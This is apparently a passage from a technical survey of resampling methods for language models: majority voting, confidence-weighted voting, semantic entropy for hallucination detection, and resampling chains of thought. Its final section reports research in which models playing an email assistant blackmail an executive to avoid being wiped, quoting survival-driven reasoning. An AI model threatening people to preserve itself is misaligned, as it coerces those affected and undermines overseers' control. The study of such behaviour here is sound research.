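- On six, the right answer has probability 0.20 and a wrong answer is the mode. Voting takes each from 0.20 to about 0, a loss of 0.20.
- On three, the right answer has probability 0.55. Voting takes each to about 1, a gain of 0.45.
- On the last, the model is never right, and voting changes nothing.

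In Bahuguna's data, voting lowered accuracy on six questions out of ten, but average accuracy still rose from 28.5% to 30%. The largest loss on a question was 47 percentage points, and the largest gain was 70.

If Qwen's vote is right 37% of the time, it is wrong 63% of the time. A question counts as harmed whenever the vote is wrong but the model sometimes gets it right, so a rate of 56.6% is about what we should expect from a model that gets most of the questions wrong. Someone who only wants as many right answers as possible should still use voting. But on a harmed question, where a single sample would occasionally be right, voting gives the same wrong answer almost every time, which looks like confidence.

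Even the average gain is less certain for Qwen than for Llama. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form his hypotheses and registered his predictions before analysing the other 151. On those 151, Qwen's average accuracy was 0.318 with or without voting. Llama's single-sample accuracy, however, was 0.273, barely above the 0.25 that guessing would give.

### Why the agreement gate failed

If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, it would be useful to tell them apart without an answer key. Choosing the best number of samples for each question would have given Qwen a score of 0.486 and Llama 0.440. Bahuguna estimates that these figures are a few points too high, because he used the same samples to choose that number and to score the result.

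His agreement gate was an attempt to get some of this gain. It drew eight samples and returned an answer if at least 75% of them gave it. Otherwise it voted over 64 samples. It scored 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, about 0.001 below always voting over 64 samples. It used 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama, so it saved computing time without improving accuracy.

Agreement among samples was a poor guide to correctness. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples for a question agreed, the shared answer was right only 52.5% of the time. At the same level of agreement, Llama was right 28.6% of the time, slightly below its 30.4% on questions where less than half of its samples agreed.

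The gate's design is also part of the problem. If six of eight samples already agree, a vote over 64 will nearly always return the same answer, so stopping early rarely changes the outcome. If they disagree, the gate triggers the full vote anyway. When the most common answer is wrong, the gate therefore has almost no way to avoid returning it, even when it detects something useful.

This doesn't explain why agreement and correctness were so weakly related, which Bahuguna calls an open problem. His first version blamed a general failure of confidence to track correctness, but he later withdrew the claim that this explained all of the failed signals.

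The COLM 2026 Workshop on Efficient Reasoning accepted that first version, but no reviewer saw the material added since. The latest version lists 24 corrections and disclosures and marks three results about a separate method as unsupported because they didn't reproduce reliably. The rates of harm held up when he rechecked them, but they come from one benchmark and two small models.

### Giving some votes more weight

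Plain voting counts a careless chain and a careful one equally. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, weight each vote by the model's own assessment of the response. In their most successful version, the program asks the model to rate a response 0 or 1 and takes the probability of the token "1" as the score $c_i$. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the answer with the most total weight wins:

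$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/T}}, \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

Here $T$ controls how much the scores matter and is separate from the sampling temperature. A very large $T$ gives plain voting, and a $T$ close to zero gives the response with the highest score.

With many samples, a weighted vote selects the answer whose probability multiplied by its average weight is largest, so it can select the right answer even when a wrong answer is the most probable. In the concentrated case above, the right answer would win if the average weight of its responses were more than 1.25 times that of responses giving the leading wrong answer.

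The researchers tested nine open models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Plain voting needed 18.6 samples on average to match weighted voting with ten. They report that weighting reduced the number of samples needed by 46% on average, or by 41% when the weighted vote used five samples. With equal numbers of samples, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% to 1.6% in relative terms, which would take a score of 70% to about 71%.

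A confidence score can be accurate overall and still be useless for weighting votes. Suppose a model scores every response to an easy question at 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, and scores every response to a hard question at 0.05 and is right 5% of the time. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but all the votes on any one question get the same weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measured how often a right response scored higher than a wrong response to the same question. With their best scoring method, this happened 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

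Bahuguna found an even weaker signal in the probability of the answer letter itself. Across questions, Qwen was somewhat more likely to assign its letter a very high probability when the response was right. Among responses to the same question, he detected no difference in this probability between right and wrong ones. Even when a response disagreed with the majority, its letter was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the nearest alternative, presumably because the chain of thought had already settled the answer.

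Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, is more sceptical about weighting. He tried seven weighting methods with eight open models on five benchmarks, drawing eight samples per problem. None of the 280 combinations beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin. Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

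The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since both are consistent with weighting improving accuracy slightly. Althoubi's benchmarks had between 83 and 500 problems, too few to reliably detect a gain of about 1%, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues used between 1,320 and 5,761 questions per set. There is better evidence that weighting reduces the number of samples needed, though the best version requires token probabilities, which are no longer available for many leading models. Asking the model to state a score from 0 to 100 avoids this requirement, and with ten samples it saved 30%.

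### Voting with reasoning models

Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models, but one wasn't available through the hosted service, and the others often reached their output limit before answering. Althoubi had more success with the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3, which can each run with reasoning on or off, so he could compare the same model with and without reasoning.

Reasoning made wrong responses more alike, which moves problems from the scattered case towards the concentrated one. The chance that two wrong responses to the same problem matched rose in all ten comparisons. For the 32B model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also made wrong responses rarer. The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the responses were right fell from 37% to 14%.

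Across Althoubi's eight models, voting over eight samples on MATH-500 removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. This raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for the non-reasoning models but only 1.1 for the reasoning models, which had fewer errors to fix. Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why Bahuguna's gate failed. Such errors may well matter for reasoning models, but Bahuguna's two models weren't reasoning models, so the effect of switching reasoning on can't explain his result.

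*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tests stronger commercial models on 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, comparing one response with a vote over five. The three models below all date from 2025.

| Model | One response | Vote of five | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 |
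| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 | 3 |

These gains are large relative to the number of errors the models made with one response, though the paper calls them negligible because each is below two percentage points. GPT-5 missed about 28 questions with one response, and voting fixed 18 of them. The paper also reports that on missed questions the models typically chose the same wrong option five times out of five. For GPT-5, this can only be true of the ten or so questions that voting still got wrong, because most of its responses to the other 18 were right. More votes would probably not help on those ten.

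*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) found that the effect of voting varied more between companies' models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini improved, mostly within the first five samples, while DeepSeek-v3.2 was already at 98% and had little to gain. Claude Opus 4.5 got worse overall, which the paper attributes to voting turning right answers into wrong ones on 23% of the easy problems.

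The Claude result is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If a problem is easy for a model, the right answer should be its most common one, so voting should select it. In Althoubi's experiments, voting gave a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of the problems that a model mostly got right. The Claude result would make sense if the problems classed as easy weren't easy for Claude, but it needs replication before anyone concludes that voting harms this model in general. The paper advises developers to test voting on their own model and type of question first, which requires a set of questions with known answers.

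## How does semantic entropy measure disagreement, and what does it detect?

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Unlike voting, it works on answers written in ordinary sentences and takes into account more than the winning answer. A high score means the model may be making its answer up, because an invented answer tends to change from one sample to the next. A low score is less informative, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

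Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They use it to detect errors they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random picks made in sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes answer "KRAS G12C", which is right, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is wrong.

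### Grouping answers by meaning

The method starts with several samples from the same prompt, usually ten. A program then tests for entailment to decide which of them mean the same thing. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass this test. "Paris" on its own isn't a claim, so the program attaches the question to each answer before comparing them.

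A second language model compares the answers. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They checked 300 answers by hand and found that its judgements were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Most of the *Nature* experiments used GPT-3.5 instead.

The program takes the samples one at a time and compares each with one member of each existing group. It adds the sample to a group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. Ten samples make 45 pairs, but if they all agree, nine comparisons are enough. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Although this is true of meanings, a model's judgements about them can be inconsistent, so the order of the samples can occasionally affect the groups.

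### From groups to a score

With $P(C_i \mid x)$ for the probability that an answer to prompt $x$ falls into group $C_i$, and $K$ for the number of groups, semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(C_i \mid x)\, \ln P(C_i \mid x).$$

The simplest way to estimate the probabilities is to count. If $n_i$ of $M$ samples fall into group $i$, the count-based form, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, takes

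$$P(C_i \mid x) \approx \frac{n_i}{M}.$$

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The score is then

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.$$

The score is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives the effective number of meanings, here about 2.2. The answers are as spread out as if they were divided evenly among slightly more than two meanings.

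| How ten samples fall into groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The likelihood-weighted form uses the model's own token probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the sampled responses in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to one:

$$P(C_i \mid x) \approx \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}.$$

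A response's probability shrinks with every token, so a group of long answers would get almost no weight. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replace each response's total log-probability with its average per token. They admit that this has little theoretical justification, although it works in practice.

Their formula also corrects a weakness in the 2023 version, which gave every group equal weight by averaging $-\ln P(C_i \mid x)$ over the groups. With groups of 7, 2 and 1, and the same shares as before, that average is 1.42 instead of 0.80, because the single stray answer counts as much as the seven that agree. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that such an average is correct only if the groups are included in proportion to their probability. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*,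 the Oxford group's blog post about the *Nature* paper, says that the newer formula gave much better results.

The two forms perform about equally well, so researchers can use the count-based form when a model's token probabilities are unavailable. For reasoning models, the count-based form may be the safer choice, because token probabilities are less informative after a chain of thought.

### Grouping errors and small samples

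Grouping errors change the score even when the model's answers stay the same. If the program wrongly splits the group of seven into four and three, the score rises from 0.80 to 1.28. If it wrongly merges the group of two into the seven, the score falls to 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a wrong split. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers were "1 October 1998" and others were "1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put them in different groups and flagged a confabulation. Someone who only wanted the year would have considered all the answers equally right. OATML describes the opposite mistake. When the question was which organ encephalitis inflames, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although they differ in this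 context.

Small samples also tend to make the score too low. Ten answers can't contain more than ten meanings, so the count-based score can't exceed 2.30, even if the model chooses evenly among 100 meanings and the true entropy is 4.61. The problem also arises with few meanings. In the Canberra example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.90, but ten draws give an average score of about 0.78, partly because Melbourne doesn't appear in 35% of such sets of ten.

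Rare meanings can affect an entropy estimate more than their probability suggests. In an example from *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025), the categories missing from the sample had a combined probability below 5% but caused most of the shortfall in the estimate.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the effect on five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used the likelihood-weighted score from 100 samples as a stand-in for the truth and found that the count-based score from ten samples was too low on average. Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. If $f_1$ of the $K$ observed meanings appeared once among $n$ samples, the basic estimate of the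 total number of meanings is

$$\frac{K n}{n - f_1}.$$

For groups of 7, 2 and 1, this gives 30/9, or about 3.3 meanings instead of the three observed. The formula fails when every answer is different, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate based on how similar the answers are. The corrected entropy was closer to the 100-sample score in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. *SENECA* (2026) also addresses small samples by estimating the probability of the meanings that didn't appear.

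An entropy estimate that is too low can still be a good detector, because detection only requires wrong answers to score higher than right ones. McCabe and colleagues found that their estimate of the number of meanings, used without calculating entropy, was among the best detectors they tested. Kuhn and colleagues had found that a raw count of the groups performed somewhat worse than entropy. McCabe and colleagues' estimate also allows for unseen meanings, which may explain part of the difference.

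### The Nature experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the score predicts wrong answers from six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school mathematics). They removed the supporting passages that some datasets provide, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study.

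For each question, a model wrote ten one-sentence answers at a temperature of 1, which the program used to compute the entropy. The model also wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which served as its official answer. GPT-4 graded that answer against the reference answer.

The main measure of success was the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a more suspicious score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset were:

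| Method | How it scores an answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its own sampled answers and judges whether the official one is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state and known right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning therefore raises AUROC by about 0.10 over naive entropy. The results were similar across model families and sizes, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81. An AUROC of 0.79 is useful for choosing which answers to check first, but if you compare a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher semantic entropy about one time in five.

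These figures cover wrong answers of every kind, including mistakes a model repeats each time, which semantic entropy can't be expected to find. The researchers therefore call them a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a major share of all errors, because semantic entropy beat embedding regression, which can in principle learn to detect other kinds of error. This second argument is weaker, because the embedding regression classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset, and a better-trained one might have outperformed semantic entropy.

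P(True) improved as the models got larger, and the researchers suggest it could become more competitive for very capable, honest models. All six models are now old, so the gap measured in 2024 is a poor guide to the gap today.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A paragraph makes many claims, and two paragraphs can agree on some and differ on others. Resampling each sentence doesn't solve this, because one new sentence may be about a person's family and another about their job. The wording and order of the facts would vary even if the model reliably got them all right.

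Farquhar and colleagues instead turn each claim into questions. They tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
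4. The program computes the entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the score for the claim.

If a biography gave someone's year of birth, one question might be "When was she born?". Three new answers with three different years would suggest that the model had made up the date. The program used a looser test of meaning here, treating two answers as the same if one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

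The biographies contained 150 claims, of which the researchers marked 45 as false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better on one measure, the accuracy of the claims left after removing the 20% rated most suspicious. The test used only 21 biographies from one model, so it shows that the approach can work but not how well it would work elsewhere. The researchers attribute most of the method's errors to badly targeted questions. The method also takes a lot of computation because it generates 18 new answers per claim.

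SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, is a simpler method related to semantic entropy. As McCabe and colleagues describe it, SelfCheckGPT samples one main response and several others, then checks each sentence of the main response for consistency with the others. It locates doubtful sentences without generating questions and, like semantic entropy, needs no outside source of facts. McCabe and colleagues report that newer methods, including semantic entropy, have consistently outperformed it.

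### Estimating the score from one response

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. Kossen and colleagues avoid most of this computation with semantic entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a token.

To train a probe, they ran a model on a set of questions and saved one hidden state per question. They then drew ten answers to each question, computed the count-based entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state. Training needs no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own samples. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model per new question.

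The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. They worked almost as well on the hidden state from just before the answer began, so the network had computed something related to the spread of answers before it produced a word. One of the highest results was on BioASQ, because it contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few meanings and so tend to have low entropy, and a probe can do well just by recognising them.

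A further experiment suggests that the probes detect more than the type of question. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had been trained without such passages.

Kossen and colleagues also compared their probes with probes trained directly on whether the model was right. The two did about equally well on familiar datasets. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model and answer length. Neither matched semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

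Probes are an exception to the rule that one response reveals little about the output distribution, but they require access to the network's internals, so a user who has only the response's text can't use one. And because a probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, there is no reason to expect it to flag an error that the model repeats in every sample.

### When all samples fall into one group

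If every sample for a question means the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0 whether the shared answer is right or wrong. Across a set of such questions, every answer gets the same score, so the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is exactly 0.5. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed a score for this case in *Semantic Energy* because, they say, nearly half of the agreed answers in some datasets are wrong.

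Ma and colleagues' method uses the logits, the raw scores that the softmax converts into token probabilities. The softmax uses only the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. Two questions can therefore produce identical probabilities even when the logits are high for one and low for the other. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits, which is lost in the conversion, is useful because earlier research found higher logits on inputs that resemble the training data than on unfamiliar ones.

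They sample and group the answers as before. For a group $C$ out of $n$ samples, the energy is

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{s \in C} \frac{1}{T_s} \sum_{t=1}^{T_s} z_t(s),$$

where $T_s$ is the number of tokens in response $s$ and $z_t(s)$ is the logit of its token number $t$. A lower energy means more confidence. If all $n$ samples fall into one group, this is just minus the average logit, which still differs from question to question.

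The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese. The last column covers only the questions on which all samples agreed, where semantic entropy scores 0.500.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
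| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

Semantic Energy recovers some information where entropy has none, but an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 is a weak signal. Ma and colleagues also warn that logits aren't a true measure of energy. The usual training loss doesn't determine their overall level, so they are informative only through side effects of how developers set up and train the network. Outside users generally can't try the method on the leading commercial models because the providers don't release logits.

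### How the method compares in 2026

Semantic entropy has had mixed results in recent tests. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports results for Falcon-7B-Instruct, one of the models in the *Nature* paper, on the same five datasets. The likelihood-weighted form's AUROC ranged from 0.665 on SQuAD to 0.831 on BioASQ. Both this form and the count-based form averaged 0.74, which is somewhat below the 2024 figures but well above guessing.

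Other results vary more. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.70 in one test and 0.46 in another, where the margin of error included the score expected from guessing. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 models that accept images as well as text, is more favourable. It finds that methods which compare the meanings of several samples have their largest lead over token-level methods on long, open-ended answers. Grouping by meaning should help most with these answers, since they can be worded in many ways.

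Semantic entropy's worst result comes from *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which compared six detectors on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy rated correct responses as more suspect than incorrect ones. The best detector asked the model to evaluate its own answer (AUROC 0.688), and the second best measured agreement between samples (0.638).

This reversal may not be reliable. Cherif used 50 questions in each of three domains, which makes 200 responses per domain, and the error rate in one domain was 37 times that in another, so the domain with the fewest errors had at most five. When a study pools domains that differ this much, differences in scores between domains can make a detector look good or bad, even if it works reasonably well within each.

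Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, found that which score detects hallucinations best depends on the model and dataset. They combine semantic entropy with several other scores. Their method compares each score with its values on questions the model is known to answer well, and raises an alarm if the scores are unusual enough. This lets them limit the rate of false alarms, but it requires a set of questions with known answers.

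Semantic entropy still looks like a reasonable detector, especially for answers in full sentences, but the clear lead it had in 2024 doesn't hold everywhere. Cherif's models are very small and Falcon-7B is from 2023, so neither study is good evidence about the leading models of 2026.

### What high and low scores leave open

A high score doesn't always indicate an error. If a model is asked to name an Australian city, ten samples could name ten different cities and all be right, yet their entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. McCabe and colleagues built a small dataset of questions like this, including one with 722 acceptable kinds of answer. They describe semantic entropy and similar scores as measures of diversity in meaning, which often accompanies error but is distinct from it.

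Low scores are harder to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method doesn't address models that are confidently wrong, whether because of their training, a systematic error in reasoning, or a tendency to mislead the user. Kuhn and colleagues had already noted that it offers no protection against deception. In the University of Oxford press release *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

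A score near zero can also come from the question or the settings. A yes-or-no question allows only two meanings, so its entropy is at most 0.69 nats unless the model hedges or refuses. In the Canberra example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the true entropy from 0.90 to 0.59, and greedy decoding cuts it to 0, though the network is the same. Scores are therefore comparable only between similar kinds of questions at the same settings.

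Entropy can also be low because a developer has fixed the answer. Suppose a company trains its chatbot never to say which political party is best. Ten samples would give ten polite refusals with the same meaning, so the entropy would be 0. The score would correctly show that the chatbot has a firm stance on the question, but not that it knows anything about the parties. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem with the biographies, where GPT-4 often declined to answer. If more than half of its answers to a question contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear", they set the uncertainty to the maximum, because repeated refusals could otherwise have looked like confident knowledge.

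An instruction can have the same effect. A model that obeys a hidden instruction to answer wrongly may name Sydney as Australia's capital ten times out of ten. Its entropy is then 0, the same as for a model that had learned the wrong capital. Running the model without the instruction might distinguish the two cases, but a user who can't see the system prompt has no way to do this.

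## Can resampling show why a model answered as it did?

Repeated answers alone don't show what caused them. But if the model writes a readable chain of thought, a researcher can restart the model from partway through the chain many times and see what it answers each time. This can show how much a written sentence affects the final answer, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model was trying to do.

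### Restarting a chain partway through

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, test how a sentence affects a model's final answer by drawing two sets of 100 continuations. The first set starts just after the sentence, so every continuation follows it. The second starts just before it, so the model writes a new sentence in its place and carries on. If the two sets lead to different final answers, the sentence affected the answer.

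One problem in the paper asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first worked toward 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model followed its first approach, fewer and fewer continuations reached 19. In sentence 13 the model proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of right answers jumped.

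Earlier researchers had measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the chain and making the model answer at once. That method misses the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model has chosen a calculation but hasn't done it yet. Bogdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 20 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model, covering ten mathematics problems. Calculations seemed to matter most when the model was forced to answer, but under resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more, presumably because a plan largely determines the calculations that follow. A second small model gave similar results.

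The method takes a lot of computation. The average chain had 144 sentences and required about 14,400 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes resampling as less local than other methods because it captures a sentence's effect through everything the model writes afterwards, rather than its direct influence on one later sentence.

### Putting a number on the difference

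For a sentence $S_i$, let $A_{S_i}$ be the final answer when the sentence stays in and $A'_{S_i}$ the answer when the model replaces it with a new sentence $T_i$. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\right].$$

The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means that only replacements with a different meaning count. Without it, a replacement might restate the original sentence, and the researcher would be comparing an idea with itself. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If outcome $a$ has probability $P(a)$ without the sentence and $Q(a)$ with it, the divergence is the sum of $P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$ over all outcomes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

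Suppose there are only two outcomes, blackmail and no blackmail, and 80% of continuations end in blackmail when a certain sentence stays in. The score then depends on what happens when the model replaces it:

| Blackmail without the sentence | Importance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.22 |
| 77% | 0.003 |
| 78% | 0.001 |

The first two rows have the same score, although the sentence encouraged blackmail in one case and discouraged it in the other. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They also point out that the score rises when probability moves between two answers that are both irrelevant to the question being studied. They instead use the plain change in the probability of one chosen answer.

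Their work also shows that resampling can reveal which sentences matter when reading the chain does not. In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first time, this had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. The second time, it found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences look equally important, and language models that judged importance from the text alone did poorly.

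### A stated motive for blackmail

Macar and colleagues used resampling to test whether a model's stated reason affects what it does. In their scenario, a model plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe Alex. Some responses threaten to expose the affair, and the reasoning behind them can include lines such as "My primary goal is survival."

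The researchers tested four open models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each, they collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function.

At first, every kind of sentence seemed to matter about equally. One problem is that a reasoning model often restates a deleted idea later. If a line about survival is deleted but the model writes a similar one three sentences later, the continuations contain the idea whether or not the original line was kept, so the outcomes can match even if the idea matters.

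Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is how many times they have to remove its content before it stays away:

1. Delete the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the count and repeat the process from the new sentence.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, or after a fixed number of rounds.

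Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, lasting roughly one to four rounds. The researchers then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the sentence's idea never came back. Planning sentences stood out, while self-preservation sentences scored about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-outcome example, scores that small correspond to the difference between 80% and 77% or 78%.

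The labelling instructions classed any plan that stressed survival as self-preservation, so influential sentences of that kind should have raised the score. When the researchers inserted sentences about survival into the chains, the blackmail rate hardly changed, which also supports the low score.

The high score for planning is harder to interpret. A plan to threaten Kyle with exposure almost describes the outcome, so a continuation that never mentions such a plan will rarely end in blackmail, whatever made the model drop the idea. The calculation keeps only those continuations, so it selects on something that happens after the deletion. Part of the score may therefore come from other causes that turned the model away from blackmail.

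The researchers also compared sentences they wrote themselves with sentences the model generated at the same point in the chain. Handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern had little effect on blackmail. Model-generated sentences with similar meanings had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues suggest that a model ignores or overwrites text that doesn't fit its own reasoning. This may depend on the task, because in mathematics problems the model ignored its own resampled sentences 32% of the time and handwritten ones only 9%.

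### What a small effect leaves open

In their conference abstract, Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". This conclusion is only about the effect of those sentences. In the full paper, they call the result a null finding and don't claim to settle whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

A motive could come from the prompt, for example. Every continuation follows the same emails about the wipe and the same instruction to analyse what the situation means for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Resampling can't measure the effect of anything both sets of continuations share. The instruction may matter a great deal, since *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Hopman and colleagues found that removing it cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%.

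The motive could also be implicit in the plan. A threat to expose Kyle unless he cancels the wipe has an obvious purpose, and deleting a separate statement about survival doesn't remove it.

A sentence can also score near zero because the answer was already settled when the model wrote it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that is easy for it. The model would reach the right answer from any point in its chain, so no step has a measured effect, even though a mistake in one of them might have led to a wrong answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that when only one step is edited, the model can often recover the answer from the others.

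Something like this may have happened in the blackmail experiment. If the chance of blackmail were 50% with or without a given sentence, comparing two samples of 100 continuations would still give an average score of about 0.01 by chance. The reported scores are well below that. Either the calculation pooled many continuations, or the outcome was nearly certain by the time these sentences appeared, so no sentence at that point could have scored much higher.

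*Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, starts from the principle that a concerning action can result from confusion as well as bad intent. It recommends listing possible explanations and then testing them, and it tries this approach in six simulated environments.

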